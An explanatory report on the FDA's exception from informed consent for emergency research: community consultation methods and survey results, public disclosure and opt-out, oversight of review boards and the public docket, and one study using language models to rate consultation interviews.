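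The company and the investigator normally run the consultation, although both want the trial to go ahead. A board can run it instead. The FDA encourages board members to attend meetings so they do not have to rely on the investigator's summary. It also warns that low attendance at a meeting does not mean that nobody objects.

The FDA distinguishes consultation from "community consent", the idea that a community's leaders can agree to research on behalf of its members. Leaders have no such power under the rule, and a favourable consultation does not replace anyone's informed consent. The board may approve a trial despite opposition, but the FDA says the board should record the objections and its reasons for going ahead.

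### Who can stop the trial

Suppose the boards in two cities approve the trial and the board in the third refuses. The third board must give its reasons in writing to the investigator and the company. The company must promptly send them to the FDA, to its other investigators, and to every other board it has asked to review this trial or a substantially equivalent one. This makes it harder to hide a refusal while looking for a more accommodating board. But the other two boards can still approve the trial, and the company decides which of its trials are substantially equivalent.

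Before the first injection in the two remaining cities, the company and investigators must tell residents about the trial's risks and expected benefits, and that most patients will not have given consent. This public disclosure is one-way, unlike consultation, which is a discussion. The FDA does not consider a legal notice, a letter to specialists and an announcement to hospital staff sufficient, even together. The company must also send copies of what it disclosed to a public FDA file.

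eCFR's *Emergency research under § 50.24 of this chapter* requires the company to monitor the trial's progress once enrolment begins. An independent data monitoring committee reviews the results as they come in. Its members typically include doctors, statisticians and ethicists, and must have no other connection with the trial. They may see early signs that the drug is killing people, or that it works so well that continuing to give others a placebo would be wrong.

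The committee can only advise the company to change or stop the trial. If the company accepts advice to stop, it must notify the FDA, the investigators and the boards within ten working days. The FDA describes no such duty for a company that rejects the advice. So although the committee knows most about the emerging risks, those with the power to stop the trial may not hear of its concerns in time.

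| Who | Before the first patient | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Company (sponsor) | Can abandon the trial | Can end the trial |
| FDA | Can refuse authorization | Can put the trial on hold |
| Review board | Can refuse or demand changes | Can demand changes or withdraw approval |
| Independent physician | Can block the board's approval | Can block renewed approval |
| Data monitoring committee | No power to stop it | Can advise the company to stop |
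| Communities consulted | Can object, but not block | No formal power |
| Representative or family | No special power | Can keep one patient out, or end her participation |

This division of power partly meets the demand for an answerable decision-maker. The company cannot approve its own trial, and either of two outside bodies can refuse it. But the communities do not choose the board's members and cannot remove them. The board may also belong to the hospital that hosts the trial, or be a commercial firm. One option the FDA recommends is adding community members with no ties to the institution to the board.

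### Reporting the results

When the trial ends, the company must disclose its results and the demographic make-up of the patients to researchers and to the communities. The FDA recommends doing so within a year. An entry in the national trial registry or an article in a medical journal may be enough for researchers but not for the public, who should be told through local news, meetings or similar channels. The FDA also expects the company to report a trial it stopped early and explain why. Otherwise another company might repeat the experiment on more people who cannot consent.

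The disclosure covers what happened to the patients but not how well the safeguards worked. In 1995 a commenter suggested tracking how often researchers reached representatives in time, how many people wanted to leave the trial afterwards, and what problems arose in consultation. The FDA promised to evaluate the rule continually but did not require extra records, because it expected its existing reports to be enough. It encouraged boards and researchers to publish their experiences.

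## How are communities consulted, and what do they say?

The 1996 rule does not prescribe a method of consultation, so researchers have held town halls, telephoned people at random, run focus groups and, more recently, advertised on Facebook. The answers they get depend heavily on whom they ask, in what setting, and how they word the questions.

### Neighbours or patients

Researchers must consult two communities: local residents, and people who have had the condition and their relatives. Local residents are easier to find, but most of them will never be in the trial. The second group knows more about what is at stake.

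*Patient and Surrogate Views of Community Consultation for Emergency Research* covers patients in emergency research trials and the people who made decisions for them. Of these respondents, 90% considered community consultation valuable. When asked whom to consult, 43% named the medical community, 41% named people with a connection to the condition, and only 5% suggested the general public in the area.

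Patients also tend to be more favourable. *Community Consultation for Prehospital Research* (Dickert, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 28 investigators and coordinators from RAMPART, a trial of paramedic treatments for prolonged seizures. These staff found people with the condition more engaged and more supportive of the trial. Patients may better understand why the research is necessary, or they may hope for a better treatment. A researcher who consults mostly patients will probably hear more approval than one who consults local residents.

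For some emergencies there is no obvious group of patients to consult. People with epilepsy have support groups, but future car crash victims do not, so researchers look for stand-ins. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) mentions motorcycle groups for trials on brain injury. It also mentions Jehovah's Witnesses, whom researchers consult about blood products because they are likely to object.

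### What each method can reveal

At a town meeting, anybody can question the researchers in public, and one person can raise a problem the researchers missed. But usually hardly anybody comes. In *Ethical Challenges with EFIC Studies* (Kusterbeck, 2026), Henry Wang, who directs emergency medicine research at Ohio State University, says a meeting might produce "only one or two questions". The RAMPART staff complained of similar problems, and generally preferred to visit meetings that existing groups had already scheduled.

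Focus groups bring a few people together with a trained moderator. The Mayo Clinic held four, with 27 participants in total, before a trial of drugs that sedate critically ill patients. Smischney, Pannu and colleagues (2018), in *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research*, report that participants demanded, without prompting from the moderators, that patients who later objected be able to withdraw their data. A questionnaire with fixed answers would have missed this. But a sample this small cannot show how common a view is, and the results depend on who turns up. Participants in three of the groups had ties to the Mayo Clinic, and those in the fourth, who did not, were more sceptical of research.

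Random telephone surveys are better for estimating how common an opinion is. A computer dials numbers in the area of the trial, and an interviewer reads a script. But people who answer the phone are not typical, and they get little chance to raise their own questions. In a convenience survey, researchers ask whoever is at hand, for example in a hospital waiting room or at a health fair. This is a practical way to find people who resemble future patients, but the results may not hold for anyone else. The amount of explanation also varies, from a long presentation at a small meeting to a few sentences at a fair.

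Social media can reach far more people. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial*, describe the campaign for TAP, a trial of a clotting treatment for badly injured patients. At the first 52 US sites, advertisements reached 11.8 million people, and researchers received 17,206 completed or partly completed surveys, about one for every 690 people reached. Each site also held at least four online meetings, but the median site drew only 38 people across all its meetings. People who scrolled past an advertisement received public disclosure at most, and only those who answered the survey or came to a meeting could give the researchers their views.

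Moving meetings online has had mixed effects. *Design and implementation of community consultation for research* (Gugel, Adams and colleagues, 2024) compared telephone, in-person and virtual consultation for two trials on inserting breathing tubes, over ten years. Virtual events drew more people and more positive feedback. But a much smaller share of attendees filled in the survey afterwards, and those who did were better educated.

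Consultation methods that explain a trial well may also make people more willing to accept it. Smischney and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals that compared interactive methods, such as meetings, with surveys. People consulted interactively understood the trial better and were more willing to take part, but they remembered fewer of its risks. Their greater willingness may therefore come partly from understanding the trial and partly from meeting a persuasive investigator.

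It is cheaper to reach many people briefly than to consult fewer people in depth. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for a trial at six hospitals that compared two common sedatives. Consultation cost about $83,000 for just over 1,000 people, or roughly $80 each. Public disclosure cost about $30,000 for 1.2 million advertisement views, or two to three cents per view. These figures exclude the coordinating centre's work.

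### What 42,448 people said

Feldman and colleagues conducted the largest study of consultation surveys. Most trial organisers include evidence of consultation in their submissions to the FDA's public file on disclosure. The team obtained all 15,958 pages of the file, covering November 1996 to October 2017. Of the 41 trials in it, 27 included survey data, from 42,448 people in the United States and Canada. Researchers had reached 41% of these people by random telephone calls and the rest by convenience sampling.

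Different survey questions asked whether people would be willing to be in the trial themselves, would accept it for a family member, thought it should take place in their community, or approved of research without consent in principle.

| What people were judging | Answers | Yes | No | Neutral or no answer | Yes, random sample | Yes, convenience sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial in their community | 14,267 | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 80.6% | 89.9% |
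| Enrolling themselves | 34,671 | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 70.0% | 74.9% |
| Enrolling a family member | 6,428 | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% |
| The exception in principle | 16,995 | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 53.8% |

The TAP survey put three of the questions to the same people and still found gaps. Of those surveyed, 88.0% thought the trial should take place in their community, but only 60.6% would want to be in it and 55.8% would want a family member in it. Differences between the people surveyed in each trial are therefore unlikely to explain all the gaps. Stephens and colleagues concede that the order of the questions may have played a part, as people could have become more favorable as they answered.

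Some researchers suggest that people hesitate to deny others the chance of a new treatment, so they approve a trial for the community even if they would not join it themselves. Feldman and colleagues reply that this cannot explain why approval in principle is so much lower than approval for the community, since both are judgements about other people. A simpler possibility is that the questions measure different things, because a person can be willing to let a trial go ahead without wanting to be in it.

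### Why the choice of question can decide the result

The FDA has never said how much approval a trial needs. If a review board required support from two-thirds of respondents, a trial with Feldman and colleagues' average results would pass on the questions about the community, oneself and a family member, but fail on the question of principle. If the board required three-quarters, the trial would pass only on the question about the community. Because researchers choose the questions, they could meet the three-quarters requirement by asking only about the community.

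The question of whether people would take part themselves seems the most relevant, because it comes closest to the consent that the exception replaces. Some researchers want boards to give it more weight. On average, 157 of every 1,000 people would refuse to take part, and another 114 would be neutral or not answer. The question about the community is closer to asking for public authorisation, which the rule does not treat as a substitute for consent. The question of principle is about the rule itself, which a local board cannot change.

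Small differences in wording also matter, because it is much easier to be okay with something than to want it. Researchers asked people in some surveys whether they would "want to be enrolled", and in others whether they would "be willing" or "be okay with being included". Sometimes different hospitals in the same trial used different versions.

Contant, McCullough and colleagues (2006), in *Community consultation in emergency research*, tested the effect of wording by randomly phrasing items positively or negatively. Wording and the method of consultation were the most significant influences on approval. About 80% of respondents would have taken part in their trial, which carried very little risk, but only 58% approved of waiving consent and 54% of assigning treatments at random. Many people were evidently willing to join a trial even though they did not approve of some of its main features.

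Researchers can also get a higher figure by counting neutral answers as support. For the sedative trial, Lewis and colleagues report that 92% of people surveyed "agreed with or were indifferent to" running it without consent. Feldman and colleagues counted neutral answers separately, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Still, in the RAMPART trial, asking people about themselves gave a fairly good forecast. According to Trauma News, 70% of the people consulted said they would agree to take part. Researchers later interviewed 59 people after an enrolment in the trial. An abstract on Stanford Health Care's website reports that 43 (73%) found the enrolment acceptable, ten found it unacceptable and six were neutral.

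### The people missing from the surveys

A forecast is less reliable if the respondents differ from the patients. Among people whose race was known, African Americans made up 16.7% of US survey respondents but 29.3% of US trial patients. Men made up 42.9% of respondents and 65.6% of patients.

This matters more because people's views differ. Feldman and colleagues found lower approval in groups that included more African Americans or more men. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of African Americans, the odds of approving the exception in principle fell by about 30%. For each ten-point increase in the share of men, the odds that a person would agree to be in the trial fell by 16%.

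A rough calculation shows how much the mismatch could matter. Approval in principle was 58.4%, which corresponds to odds of 1.40. Raising the share of African Americans from 16.7% to 29.3% is an increase of 12.6 points, which multiplies the odds by

0.703^1.26 ≈ 0.64

The odds drop to about 0.90, and approval to 47%. Using the limits of the 95% confidence interval gives a range of 41% to 54%. The respondents most like the patients in this one respect might therefore be evenly split or mostly unwilling to endorse the rule.

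The calculation assumes that a pattern seen across groups would also hold if one group's makeup changed, which may be wrong. Groups with more African American members could also differ in income or age, and the estimate rests on only 16 groups. There is little evidence on individuals. Trauma News reports that in one brain-injury trial, 55% of black respondents accepted their own enrolment without consent, compared with 83% of white respondents, but only 11 respondents were black. In the sedative trial, the organisers held a session specifically for black participants, who pointed to past research misconduct and asked the team to work actively to build trust.

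Feldman and colleagues could not tell why the surveys missed so many African Americans. Researchers may have called the wrong neighbourhoods, or African Americans may have answered less often. Many teams made a special effort to contact African American groups, but even in convenience samples African Americans' share rose only to 17.5%. No team weighted the answers by race. Some gave men's answers more weight, but they matched the share of men in the general population, not among likely patients.

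Newer digital surveys mostly have the same aim. *Exception From Informed Consent Community Consultation Surveys* (Keister, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) examined whether respondents to an online survey for Pedi-PART, a trial of how paramedics help critically ill children to breathe, matched the communities it was meant to cover. Wang, who worked on the study, told Kusterbeck that there were only minor differences between respondents in the 6,630 completed surveys and the census data. The method was also fast, taking between five and 28 days to collect 200 surveys in a community.

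That is a real improvement on an empty town hall meeting. But a sample that matched the US census would be about 13% African American and half male, so it would still differ considerably from the patients in past trials. Online samples can also miss other groups, such as older people. *Community consultation for exception from informed consent studies* compares people who answered a market-research survey with the local population for a blood transfusion trial. People aged 65 and over made up about 4% of the respondents but between 17% and 21% of the population.

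The sedative trial's researchers instead surveyed 789 patients and relatives in hospital waiting rooms. About 26% of them identified as black. Waiting rooms may be a better place to find likely patients, but they leave out people who avoid hospitals.

### Deliberation

In a structured deliberation, participants first learn about the trial and then discuss a set of options. Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Public Deliberation as a Novel Method for an Exception From Informed Consent*, used this method for a proposed trial in injured children. They recruited 102 people from communities where many children suffer serious injuries, and divided them into eight sessions. About 47% were black, but only about a quarter were men.

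Participants voted on three options for researchers: enrol children without trying to get consent, enrol them without consent only after trying to reach a parent, or enrol them only with consent. Trying to reach a parent first was the most popular, with 56 votes (55%). Another 32 people voted to enrol without trying, 13 voted to require consent, and one rejected all three options.

An ordinary survey with a single question might have shown only that 86% of people (88 of 102) accepted enrolment without consent in some form. But fewer than a third were content for researchers not to look for a parent. The majority's condition, that researchers look for a parent, is close to what the FDA already requires. This is some evidence that the rule reflects what people want once they have thought about it.

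About 77% of participants said they had enough information to make an informed decision about the trial. This does not show that they understood it better than survey respondents would have, a comparison Powers and colleagues leave to future research. Deliberation takes much more time per person than a survey, so it will probably continue to involve few people.

### Using language models to read the answers

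Long interviews produce more text than a board can easily read. In *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help, using consultation interviews from PediDOSE, a trial of how paramedics choose drug doses for children with seizures. PECARN's *Can AI Help Us Better Understand Community Perspectives in Clinical Trials?* reports a total of 102 interviews from nine sites.

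The models rated each answer from very negative to very positive, and three people rated a sample of 123 answers. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4, the best of the five models, scored 0.69 against the average human rating, while the human reviewers scored between 0.78 and 0.92 against one another. GPT-4 and a human gave opposite ratings in about 5% of cases. When sorting answers by theme, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, roughly 87% of the time.

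These were models from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. The harder problem is that a summary of average sentiment can hide an unusual but important point. At the Mayo Clinic, people who supported the trial made the most consequential comment, a demand about data, and a sentiment score would have recorded them as favourable. Sorting answers by theme is more promising, provided someone reads the originals.

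### Did consultation change the trials?

Most publications on consultation describe how many people researchers reached and what they thought, but not what the researchers did about it.

| Consultation | Reported effect on the protocol |
|---|---|
| 27 trials (Feldman and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Deliberation on injured children (Powers and colleagues) | None reported |
| RAMPART (Dickert and colleagues) | None reported; staff gave this aim the least support |
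| Mayo Clinic (Smischney and colleagues) | Changed the rules on withdrawing data, in part |
| Breathing-tube trials (Gugel and colleagues) | None reported; local leaders helped plan how to reach the public |
| TAP (Stephens and colleagues) | None reported |
| Pedi-PART (Keister and colleagues) | None reported; the study concerned who responded |
| PediDOSE (Kornblith and colleagues) | Not measured; the AI analysis came afterwards |
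| Sedative trial (Lewis and colleagues) | Changed documents, messages and staff training; number of changes unknown |

The clearest case of consultation changing a study comes from the Mayo Clinic. The researchers added a right to withdraw data, both because the focus groups wanted it and because the review board was uneasy about enrolling people without consent. But long before the consultation, the FDA had banned removing data that researchers had already collected. After several meetings with the regulators, the researchers settled on a compromise that gave the focus groups only part of what they had asked for. Patients could exclude data from study procedures that took place after the researchers had spoken to them or their representative, but everything collected before that stayed in.

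In the sedative trial, consultation began while the plans were in draft. Early sessions with former patients and relatives led the team to rely on social media more than on television and radio. Later sessions affected how staff told patients and families about the trial. Six patient representatives also had full votes on the trial's steering committee, which the rule does not require. Lewis and colleagues say the coordinating centre acted on many recommendations, but nobody kept a running count of the changes or who prompted them.

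Changes may be rare for innocent reasons. A trial at dozens of hospitals has to treat patients in much the same way at each one, so one community cannot easily alter the design. People may also have raised no objection that called for a change. Jay Brenner, an emergency physician, told Kusterbeck that communities often worry about patients missing out on standard treatment, and that researchers most often respond by including that treatment in the protocol. Consultation can also show respect even when it changes nothing. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* argues that consultation has value in itself, though more value "the more substantive and less performative" it is.

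A less innocent explanation is that researchers sometimes discount what they hear. In the TAP survey, 38% of those asked about their concerns chose "patients should not lose the right to provide consent for themselves", the most common reason for not wanting to be in the trial. The central review board approved all 52 sites. Stephens and colleagues take the response as a sign that people misunderstood the question or that it was poorly worded, because it said that they would be unable to consent. But a person can understand that she would be unconscious and still object to anyone enrolling her in research.

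Such cases add to the criticism that consultation is a token exercise, but the FDA's records are too incomplete to show whether it is true. The agency requires trial organisers to submit evidence of public disclosure but not of consultation, and 14 of the 41 trials on file had no survey data. Feldman and colleagues recommend that the FDA require investigators to document whether and how they amended a protocol in response to a community's concerns.

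## Does public disclosure reach people in time for them to refuse?

Consultation involves only a small part of any community. Everyone else has to learn about a trial through public disclosure, and people who would refuse have to learn about it before the emergency, since they may be unconscious afterwards. The FDA says researchers should publish enough "to allow a reasonable assumption" that the broader community knows about the trial, but it does not require them to check whether the assumption is true. A few have checked and found that mass publicity did a poor job of informing people.

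### What researchers disclose, and how people opt out

The FDA expects researchers to disclose a trial's risks and expected benefits, the alternative treatments, and how they will select patients and look for relatives. They should also report concerns raised in consultation and any changes they made in response. The agency recommends several channels, such as household mailings, newspapers, talk radio and material for homeless people or people who do not speak English. The results researchers publish after the trial should include the number and nature of any harmful effects.

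If a review board decides to offer an opt-out, the publicity should explain how it works. People might wear a bracelet, carry a card or have a note on their driving licence. The FDA recommends training ambulance and emergency room staff to look for these.

The PAMPer trial shows how much people may have to do to refuse after a public disclosure. From May 2014 to October 2017, it tested giving plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly injured patients in air ambulances. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports that residents could request an opt-out bracelet by phone or email. But the publicity ran in 2012 and 2013. Someone who heard the last of the publicity would have had to get a bracelet and wear it for nearly four years, and the crew would have had to notice it while treating her.

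People who refuse would not need to wear the bracelet if their names were on a registry, but the crew would need to know an unconscious patient's name to check it. An opt-in registry, listing only people who agree in advance, would protect everyone who had never heard of the trial. Wayne Triner, an emergency physician, considers this impractical. He says in *Survey offers insight into informed consent* (2007) that so few people would hear about the registry and sign up that researchers "would not enroll anybody".

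Few people request opt-out bracelets. At one site of a cardiac arrest trial that ran from 2007 to 2009, 50 people asked for 60 bracelets marked "NO STUDY". Nelson, Deiorio and colleagues (2013) surveyed 46 of them in *Why persons choose to opt out of an exception from informed consent*. Most (70%) agreed that emergency research is important, but 87% objected to any research without consent. Some worried about how the trial would affect their end-of-life wishes, and others had misunderstood the protocol. Since most of those surveyed objected to the exception itself, better information about the trial would probably not have changed their minds.

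### The PAMPer interviews

In the first half of 2019, Campwala and colleagues tried to phone all 169 patients the trial had enrolled at its Pittsburgh site and their surrogates, who were mostly close relatives. They interviewed 93 people (36 patients and 57 surrogates). None remembered hearing about the trial through public disclosure or consultation, and none had known about the opt-out. Eight (8.6%) said they would have used it, but 84 (90.3%) were glad the patient had been enrolled.

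These last two figures are consistent, since all eight could be among the nine people who were not glad. If 8.6% of all 169 patients would have opted out, the trial enrolled about 15 people in Pittsburgh who would have stayed out if they had known how.

The interviews covered only 70 of the 169 patients. Forty-one patients had died before the interviews began, and surrogates took part for only nine patients who had died. Another 32 people declined to participate, and seven found the death too painful to discuss. People who resented the enrolment may have been less willing to talk, so the interviews could overstate the share who were glad of it.

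Some respondents may also have heard a radio advertisement in 2013 and forgotten it by the time they were interviewed. The median interview took place three and a half years after the injury, and 45 of the 93 respondents did not remember the enrolment. An advertisement forgotten before the injury could not have helped anyone refuse, but the interviews cannot show when people forgot. The sample is also small. Even if everyone had remembered perfectly, finding no awareness among 70 patients and their families would be compatible with a true awareness rate of up to about 4%.

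Hindsight affects the approval figures more. Plasma turned out to lower mortality by 9.8 percentage points. The interviewer asked people for their opinions three times: before mentioning any result, after revealing the real one, and after asking them to imagine that plasma had made no difference or done harm.

| Share who agreed with | No result mentioned | Real, positive result | Imagined neutral or negative result |
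|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment without consent in their own case | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| Enrolment without consent in the trial generally | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

People's approval in their own case differed by 15 points depending on the result, which the researchers could not have known when they enrolled the patient. People were therefore judging partly by how things turned out, and someone deciding in 2013 whether to wear a bracelet could not have known that.

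People can be glad they were enrolled in a trial and still object to being enrolled without consent. Relias Media's *Controversy Surrounds Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment* describes a survey of 317 patients and surrogates from a trial on prolonged seizures, in which 90% were glad of the enrolment or neutral about it, but 27% objected to enrolment without prior consent.

### What an unknown right is worth

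A right to refuse protects a person only if she knows about it in time and can then use it. Let *k* be the chance that someone who would refuse knows about the right before the emergency, and *u* the chance that, if she knows, she can make her refusal count. The chance that the right keeps her out of the trial is

*k* × *u*

For the PAMPer respondents, *k* appears to have been zero, so the right gave them no protection, however well the bracelets worked. Suppose instead that 8% of people knew, and that half of the objectors who knew got a bracelet, wore it and had the crew notice it. The right would then protect 4% of objectors. In a trial with 1,000 eligible patients, 86 of whom would refuse, the trial would exclude three or four of those 86 and enrol the other 82 or 83.

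People who distrust research may follow news about it more closely, so *k* could be higher among objectors than among other people. Disclosure can also do good without helping anyone refuse, for example by letting journalists and other researchers criticise a trial. But a board that counts the opt-out as a protection for patients needs some evidence about both *k* and *u*.

### How many people know

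The 8% figure comes from a survey about PolyHeme, a blood substitute. In *Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research*, Triner, Jacoby and colleagues (2007) questioned 497 emergency department patients and visitors while a PolyHeme trial was under way in their community. Only 39 had heard of the trial, and 19 could name a risk or benefit. Awareness stayed low even though about half of the respondents answered after widespread media reports on the trial. Because the trial was still running, forgetting explains less of this result than it might in PAMPer.

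Awareness can be much higher where researchers speak to people directly.

| Who was asked | How researchers spread the word | Aware of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 93 PAMPer patients and surrogates | Radio, newspapers, random phone calls, websites, videos, flyers | 0% |
| 497 emergency department patients and visitors | Consultation and public notification | 8% |
| 93 parents of children in intensive care | Posters, brochures and a spoken explanation on admission | 81% |
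| 124 villagers in the Gambia | Village meetings and word of mouth | 93% |

The third row comes from a review, *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research*, and the fourth from a Gambian study, *Community sensitization and decision‐making for trial participation*. The Gambian study was not emergency research, and researchers later asked each villager for consent. Only 39% of those surveyed had attended a meeting, but households sent representatives who told the others, a system that an American city does not have.

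PAMPer's publicity came before researchers began to rely on social media, which reaches more people for less money. In the sedative trial that Lewis and colleagues describe, advertisements made up only $8,291 of the cost of disclosure, and the rest was staff time. But while 8,000 of 176,100 viewers at one hospital clicked through to the trial's website, only 209 of about 301,000 did at another. Some campaigns were also short, and one hospital advertised for just eight days.

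The advertisements for TAP, the clotting-treatment trial, reached 11.8 million people, but only 134 per 1,000 residents at the median site. Stephens and colleagues report that the main page of the median site's website had 2,936 views and its page on opting out had 12. The 52 sites together received four requests to opt out.

More people objected to the trial than the four requests suggest. In the same campaign's survey, 15.2% of respondents, or about 2,600 people, said they would not want to be in it. Some of these objections may be mild, since saying no in a survey takes almost no effort, but the low odds of being enrolled probably better explain why so few people made requests. TAP plans to enrol 8,000 patients at 120 centres. If each centre enrols the same number, the 52 sites will enrol about 3,500, or one for every 3,400 people the advertisements reached. Even a firm objector might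 reasonably decide that so small a risk was not worth wearing a bracelet for. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the lack of a request what she would say if she were the patient in the ambulance.

The reports on both campaigns omit how many of the patients later enrolled had seen an advertisement. A board would need this figure, and researchers could get it by asking patients or relatives when informing them of the enrolment.

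### Telling patients in person

Hospitals can give people a better chance to refuse when the emergency happens to someone who is already a patient. Catherine Ross, a paediatrician, was preparing a trial of epinephrine for children in intensive care whose blood pressure suddenly drops. Her team interviewed 60 families on the ward. *Use Caution When Leveraging Exception from Informed Consent Rule* (2023) explains that staff could tell families about the trial personally and let them opt out. Some families wanted more time to decide, so the team changed its plan to allow a second conversation.

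Talking with parents also revealed mistakes that a poster would not have revealed. Some parents wrongly believed that their child's medical history, most often high blood pressure, ruled out enrolment. A parent who believes this has no reason to opt out, even if she objects to the trial.

Ross says that the feasibility of personal disclosure depends mainly on how many patients are at risk for each one who enters the trial. If one in ten patients on a ward will qualify, staff must speak to ten families per enrolment, but for TAP they would have to speak to thousands. Ross also warns that telling every hospital patient about a rare and deadly event could frighten many people who will never experience it. If researchers can identify nearly everyone who will qualify, they should ask for consent instead. Personal disclosure therefore suits the cases in between, where staff can reach the people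 at risk but too few of them will qualify for full consent to be practicable.

A British and Australian trial, neoGASTRIC, uses a similar approach outside the US rule. It tests whether neonatal units can stop routinely measuring what is left in babies' stomachs. According to its protocol, *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, parents receive a leaflet on admission and almost always have at least 24 to 48 hours to opt out. *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* reports that few parents opted out, and none of those who did objected to the lack of full consent. The low number of opt-outs is better evidence of agreement here than in TAP, because parents had the information and an easy way to refuse. But they considered the trial low-risk, so they might be less comfortable with opt-out consent for an experimental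 drug.

Having the choice can be a burden. The review that reported 81% awareness also describes a survey of 91 parents, 15% of whom would have opted out of resuscitation research. Some of them found the decision stressful, but parents generally wanted to know about the research and be able to refuse.

### After enrolment

The FDA recommends that researchers tell the patient or her family about the enrolment in person or, failing that, by a method that confirms delivery, such as a registered letter. It advises against simply sending families to a website. Researchers do not need consent to keep the patient in the trial, although the PAMPer team did ask for it.

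People do not always remember such conversations, as with the 45 PAMPer respondents who had forgotten the enrolment. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* reports better recall in INCEPTION, a cardiac arrest trial, but about 22% of a small group of respondents still could not recall being informed. Relatives said the strain of a resuscitation and a stay in intensive care made it hard to take anything in.

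A patient who leaves the trial at this point mainly limits what researchers can learn about her from then on. The FDA says they may not look at her later medical records without permission, though they can still check public records to see whether she has died.

Outside the United States, practice varies when a patient dies before anyone can tell her about the trial. *Systematic analysis of approaches used in cardiac arrest trials to inform relatives* (Pocock, Dove and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trials that contact relatives directly, those that leave information for them to find, and those that make no attempt to inform them. In Britain, *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)* found that many trials have no process for telling bereaved relatives about the trial.

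The usual reason for not telling bereaved parents is to spare them distress, but outsiders may misjudge what these parents want. *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes* cites research in which 66% of bereaved parents favoured disclosure after a child's death, while 57% of parents who had not lost a child preferred not disclosing.

Nobody seems to have measured how often results reach the communities where trials took place. The US rule does not require researchers to send the results to each patient, and Campwala and colleagues say that many patients never receive them. Jon Merz, a bioethicist, and a colleague tried to find every trial run under the exception by searching the web and the national trial registry and writing to investigators. They had found 110 by April 2022, and Merz said in *Use Caution When Leveraging Exception from Informed Consent Rule* that the most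 notable finding was how hard the trials were to identify. A former patient without a researcher's time and contacts would probably find it even harder.

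## Who checks that the safeguards were carried out?

Researchers normally run the community consultation, arrange the publicity and write the reports on both, so the emergency research exception depends on someone else checking their work. Several checks exist, but each covers only part of what happens.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Review board | The trial plan, and what researchers report about consultation | Other boards' objections, unless the company passes them on |
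| FDA inspection | Gaps in the records of a board or a researcher | Problems that left no record, and anything too recent for the last visit |
| Public docket | What a company told the public | Trials missing from the docket, and whether anybody noticed the publicity |
| Data monitoring committee | Deaths and side effects in one trial | Consultation, disclosure, and patterns across several trials |
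| Journal article | The trial's results | Safeguards that the article leaves out |

### Boards and inspectors

A review board can judge a consultation inadequate, but the rule sets no minimum for the board to apply. In Relias Media's *Ethics of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Research*, Terri Schmidt, an emergency physician at Oregon Health & Science University, recalls that only four people came to a meeting about the university's first trial under the exception. The head of the board said the researchers needed better ways to engage the community, but he planned to approve the trial anyway.

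The FDA inspects the boards. Its instructions to inspectors, *Institutional Review Boards* (2025), describe surveillance inspections, for which the agency selects boards each year, and inspections "for cause". Inspectors normally announce visits in advance, and the agency sometimes examines records remotely instead. Inspectors mainly check whether the board's practices and procedures follow the regulations. An inspector may therefore find that a board never recorded a decision the rule requires, but is unlikely to find that a well-documented town meeting gave people too little information about the risks.

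### The trials missing from the docket

In principle, anyone can use the FDA's public file of company disclosures, docket 95S-0158, to see which trials have enrolled people without consent and what the public was told about them. *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) reviewed the 41 trials in the docket up to October 2017. The team later took its consultation surveys from the same set of trials.

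Many more trials had taken place than the 41 in the docket. *A Census of Clinical Trials Conducted Under the US Exception from Informed Consent Rule* (Snyder and Merz, 2022) first reported Merz's search for every trial under the exception. It counted 105 run or planned, slightly fewer than his later figure. Snyder and Merz may have missed some, since only 65 of the 99 researchers they wrote to replied. Of the 105 trials, 77 had finished, 63 of them by the end of 2016. Even if all 41 trials in the docket were among those 63, it was missing at least 22 of them, more than a third.

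Snyder and Merz could not explain the gap. Companies may not have sent their documents, or the FDA may not have filed them. Outsiders cannot easily find out which, because the FDA treats the application numbers as confidential. The gap also weakens the evidence from the consultation surveys, which give too favourable a picture if the companies that did not send documents to the docket also consulted less carefully.

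### What early stopping shows

Nine of the 77 finished trials were small pilots. Thirty (44%) of the other 68 stopped early. Seventeen stopped for safety or futility, meaning the trial had become unlikely to show a benefit, and nine stopped for poor recruitment. Only four of the 17 stopped over safety concerns, and two of those also stopped for futility.

These figures are fairly encouraging about independent monitoring, because in a quarter of the full trials somebody looked at the results and stopped enrolling people in a failing experiment. But Snyder and Merz recorded the reasons researchers gave for stopping, not what the monitoring committees had advised, so their figures cannot show how often a company ignored its committee.

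It is less clear what the figures imply about risk. In the large reviews that Snyder and Merz cite, between 11% and 20% of ordinary trials stopped early, mostly because too few people enrolled. Trials under the exception may have stopped more often partly because they were watched more closely. The exception requires a monitoring committee, which many ordinary trials lack. Cardiac arrest patients also live or die quickly, so a committee has useful results while enrolment is still going on.

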